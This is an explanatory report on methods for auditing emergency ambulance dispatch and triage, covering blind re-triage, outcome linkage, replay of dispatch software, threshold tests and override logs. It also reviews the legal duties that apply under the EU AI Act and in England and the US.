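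The next comparison in Denver will be harder. Focal News' *Denver's 911 Overhaul* (2026) reported that from 23 November the city would change how it classifies calls and which patients get ambulances first. If slow Priority 1 responses then become rarer, ambulances may be faster or the city may be putting fewer calls into Priority 1. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to classify a sample of the new calls under the old rules.

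### Judging the same calls again

Control rooms already review recorded calls, but mainly to check that call-takers followed the script. A blind re-triage would test whether the response-time target had influenced the category assigned to a call. The auditor would draw a random sample of calls and remove the address, the original category and the response time. Clinicians would then listen to the recordings and categorize each call. No ambulance service is known to have published an audit of this kind.

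The useful comparison is between callers who were near a free ambulance and callers who were not. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Free ambulance within 8 minutes | No free ambulance within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Top category, according to reviewers | 60 | 60 |
| Top category, according to the control room | 62 | 42 |
| Calls the control room moved down from the top category | 8 | 24 |
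| Calls the control room moved up into it | 10 | 6 |

Reviewers and call-takers will always disagree on some calls, but honest disagreements should go in both directions about equally often. They do for callers near an ambulance. For the other callers, the control room ranked the patient lower than the reviewers did in 24 of the 30 disagreements, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 samples. This is the pattern to expect if staff were keeping calls out of the top category when an ambulance could not arrive in time, as many English staff alleged.

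Reviewers can judge only what is on the call recording, so they will not notice a heart attack if nobody asked about chest pain. If they use the control room's own script, they will also repeat its mistakes. For example, if the script puts every fainting fit in the top category, reviewers who follow it will agree with the call handlers every time.

### Following patients after the call

To judge whether a category was right, and not just consistent, auditors need to know what happened to the patient. Leeds Institute for Data Analytics' *Assessing patient safety inequities in ambulance non-conveyance* describes a project that links Yorkshire ambulance records from 2019 to 2023 with other health records in Bradford. Researchers followed patients for 30 days after the 999 call, whether or not a crew took them to hospital, and looked for repeat calls, visits to a GP or emergency department, intensive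 care and death. If a patient was left at home and died a week later, the ambulance service's own records would show only a completed visit. Linked records can reveal the death, but they cannot establish that a trip to hospital would have prevented it, and they have the usual weaknesses of outcome measures.

A much larger Yorkshire study shows how much researchers can learn from call records without that link. *Call Rates, Acuity and Outcomes Across Deprivation Quintiles* (Wilson, 2026) analysed 1,748,057 calls to 999 and 111 between May 2024 and February 2026, using each incident's postcode to find out how deprived the area was.

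| | Most deprived fifth of areas | Least deprived fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 688,950 | 212,803 |
| Calls per 1,000 residents a year | 229.0 | 139.7 |
| Median age of callers | 56 | 78 |
| Share of calls in Category 1 | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Calls in Categories 3 to 5 that ended in a journey to hospital | 27.9% | 37.7% |

The most deprived areas produced 3.2 times as many calls as the least deprived, but about twice as many people live in them, so the ratio per person is 1.64. An auditor who used the first ratio would greatly exaggerate how much more often people in deprived areas call.

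The last row shows that crews took a smaller share of the less urgent patients to hospital from the poorest areas than from the richest. Age alone could explain this, even if treatment was fair. For example, crews everywhere might take 15% of such patients under 65 to hospital and 48% of older ones. If 60% of callers in the poorest areas are under 65, compared with 30% in the richest, crews will take 28% of patients to hospital from the poorest areas and 38% from the richest, which is almost exactly the gap in the data. Those transport rates are invented, so the example doesn't prove that treatment was fair. Wilson names the lack of adjusted analyses as a major limitation.

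People in the most deprived areas were also the most likely to call again within 72 hours (15.0%, compared with 13.0% in the group with the lowest rate). Some may have called again because the service missed something, and others because they could not get a GP appointment. Wilson linked calls to one another but not to hospital or death records, which would help to distinguish these reasons. The main results also do not include waiting times, so the study cannot show whether poorer patients waited longer.

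A fairness audit would need the waiting time for every call, sorted by area, deprivation and call category. The New Orleans auditors published some of this information as average response times by ZIP code, which can reveal a neglected district. However, averages may obscure a few very long waits, and they cannot distinguish delays caused by bad policy from those caused by long travel distances.

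Sorting by category is also complicated because a call's category can change. SparkyData's *The ambulance is slower* (2026), an independent analysis of New York City's figures, found that in the year to June 2026 ambulances took about 1 minute 45 seconds longer, on average, to reach patients whose calls ended up in a life-threatening category. For calls that were urgent from the start, the increase was about a minute. Either patients whose calls staff upgraded later were waiting much longer than before, or there were more of them. An audit that used only the first category would have missed the larger increase.

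Publishing the results may matter as much as collecting them. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment by Judith Hibbard and colleagues in which a public report ranked 24 Wisconsin hospitals, a second group of hospitals received a private report, and a third group received none. Hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve. Their managers were worried about their reputations, although the hospitals had not lost patients. The same worry gave English ambulance trusts a reason to alter their recorded response times, so anyone who publishes a ranking should check the records behind it.

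### Replaying past calls

All of these checks work on a control room that uses software. An auditor can also rerun a month of the software's decisions under different instructions, which is impossible with human dispatchers because they remember what happened.

To replay past calls, an auditor needs the time, place and category of every call, and the position and status of every ambulance. The auditor runs the dispatch program on those records with its usual objective, then again with others, such as the lowest mean response time or the highest expected survival. Comparing the runs shows which patients wait longer under each objective. Researchers routinely test new programs this way, as in the Hong Kong study of second ambulances, and a service could use the same method to audit a program it already has.

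Auditing is harder because each decision affects later ones. If the second run sends a different ambulance to the first patient, the ambulances will be in different places when the next call comes in. The auditor can let these changes accumulate, which gives a realistic picture of the whole month but makes it hard to tell why any one patient got a different ambulance. The auditor can also reset every ambulance to its actual position before each call, which isolates each decision but ignores its effect on later patients. It makes sense to do both.

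A replay also inherits any errors in the original records. If staff ranked remote callers too low, every run will treat those callers as less urgent than they were. Travel times for ambulances that were never sent are always estimates.

The closest published example from a city concerns a dispatch rule rather than an algorithm. San Diego used to alert an ambulance and a fire crew at the same time, but now sends the ambulance first and adds a fire crew after triage if the patient needs one. The San Diego Office of the City Auditor's *2026 High-Risk Re-Review* (2026) estimates that the current rule adds an average of 58 seconds to the response to the most severe emergencies. The auditor's summary, *Fire-Rescue Department's Emergency Medical Response Process Highlights* (2026), lists the time to first arrival as 5 minutes 26 seconds under the old rule and 6 minutes 24 seconds under the new one.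 It also reports that the share of fire crews cancelled on medical calls fell from 21% to 9–10%.

On the Ontario curve, that delay would lower the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest from 10.9% to 8.7%. But the city has more fire crews free for the next emergency. The auditor recommended that the department report on the trade-off every year, so that the public and city leaders know about it. Any service that changes its dispatch software could do the same.

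### Moving the limit by a minute

An auditor could measure how much a threshold influences a program's choices by replaying the same month of calls twice, once with the limit at eight minutes and once at nine, and counting the patients who get a different ambulance. The patients are the same in both runs, so the change in the limit must explain the different assignments.

The coverage rule that Jagtenberg and colleagues tested shows how this can happen. Suppose one free ambulance is 2 minutes from a patient and another is 8 minutes 30 seconds away, and sending the nearer one would leave more expected calls uncovered. With an eight-minute limit, the program sends the nearer ambulance because only that one can arrive in time. With a nine-minute limit, both count as on time, so the program sends the farther one. If the patient is in cardiac arrest, that choice lowers the chance of survival on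 the Ontario curve from 23.1% to 5.2%.

The table gives invented results for a month of 10,000 calls. The second program's objective adds a penalty for each minute a patient waits, rather than setting a limit.

| | Program that maximizes coverage | Program that penalizes every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Calls replayed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Same ambulance with both limits | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| Different ambulance, shorter wait | 250 | 0 |
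| Different ambulance, longer wait | 350 | 0 |

For the first program, the limit determined which ambulance went to 600 patients, or 6%. The auditor should return the ambulances to their real positions before each call, because otherwise one changed decision could alter many later ones and inflate the count. It also helps to run the month twice with the limit at eight minutes. If the program breaks ties at random, some assignments will differ between the two runs, and the auditor should not count those.

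Not all of the 600 were harmed, since some got help sooner and, for most of the rest, a few minutes would make no difference to survival. The auditor would need to look at the 350 longer waits one by one, starting with the most urgent. A count of zero would not mean that the objective is good, because a program that ignores pain or never sends anybody to the most remote village would also score zero.

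The test is less useful for models that assess calls. If a model learned from categories that staff chose with the eight-minute target in mind, it may have absorbed the target's influence without having a time limit that the auditor can change. Changing the patient's address would be a better test. If the same words produce a lower score when the call appears to come from a village, the auditor should find out why.

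No ambulance service is known to have used the threshold test. A service could run it with little more than its existing program and records, although the dispatch software vendor might have to allow access to the setting.

### Testing software beside human dispatchers

Before a program influences any decisions, a control room can run it silently. The program makes a recommendation for each call, nobody in the control room sees it, and an auditor later compares it with what the dispatcher did. This can reveal dangerous recommendations, frequent false alarms and worse results for callers with strong accents, without risk to patients. In the Copenhagen trial, a computer similarly hid about half of the alerts.

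In the same trial, the model detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts made no clear difference. A silent test would miss this because it measures only the program, while the care patients get depends on how people respond to it.

Once the program is in use, the control room can keep an override log, which records each recommendation, what the dispatcher did instead and why. The Swedish trial recorded both recommendations and choices. A cluster of overrides on one housing estate might mean that the map is wrong. But overrides reveal only the mistakes that dispatchers notice. If dispatchers override 100 of 1,000 recommendations and 5% of the other 900 are wrong, they will have accepted 45 mistakes. The auditor should therefore review a random sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations. Managers also shouldn't penalise overrides, because dispatchers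 would then accept more bad recommendations, and the drop in overrides would look like an improvement.

The strongest test is to randomly choose which calls use the software, as the Copenhagen and Swedish trials did for tools that assess patients. This is less suitable for a program that assigns ambulances, because sending one to a patient in one group changes which ambulances are left for patients in the other. A better design for such a program would switch it on and off in randomly chosen weeks, or introduce it in a random order across several control rooms. Evaluators could compare services in England because it introduced its longer triage time in stages, but not in Wales, which changed everywhere at once.

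There are no reports of a control room running a randomized trial of a program that assigns ambulances. Such a trial would probably be too small to detect a difference in deaths, but it could measure total waits from the moment the call connects, the number of very long waits, and how ill patients were when crews arrived.

### What the law requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists AI systems intended to evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients as high-risk, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, one module that does any of these things can make the whole system high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says the guidelines will not be binding even when final. The Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI, so a fixed instruction to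 send the closest ambulance might fall outside it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new date for systems of this kind as 2 December 2027, both for the companies that provide them and for the organisations that use them. datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, a deadline that matters for control rooms that already have such software.

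RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* lists risk management, registration and a conformity assessment among the duties. The Act also requires the provider to check the training data and to design the system so that it keeps logs automatically and people can oversee it. The ambulance service must assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when it is using the system on them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

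The Act normally lets providers of dispatch software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the software can pass without an outside audit. The Act also does not specifically require a replay or a blind re-triage. The logs would make both much easier if the service kept them for long enough and let an auditor see them.

The Act does not cover an English ambulance service that uses such a program in England, although a company selling it in the EU would have to comply there. English services must still time their responses by NHS England's rules, and NHS clinical-safety standards require both the service and the software's maker to record hazards and justify the system's safety. Equality law requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect groups defined by characteristics such as race, age and disability. Deprivation is not one of these, so an audit like the Yorkshire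 study depends more on someone choosing to do it.

American services have no federal response-time limit, and no federal list like Annex III binds a city's ambulance service. General privacy and civil-rights laws apply, but most specific duties come from local ordinances and contracts, which vary. The standard that auditors used in New Orleans was voluntary for the city. Denver's contract defined when the response-time clock started, but Denver Health used a different starting point for almost four years. Seattle did not tell callers about its AI prompts, but a European city that introduced a new system of that kind after December 2027 would have to.
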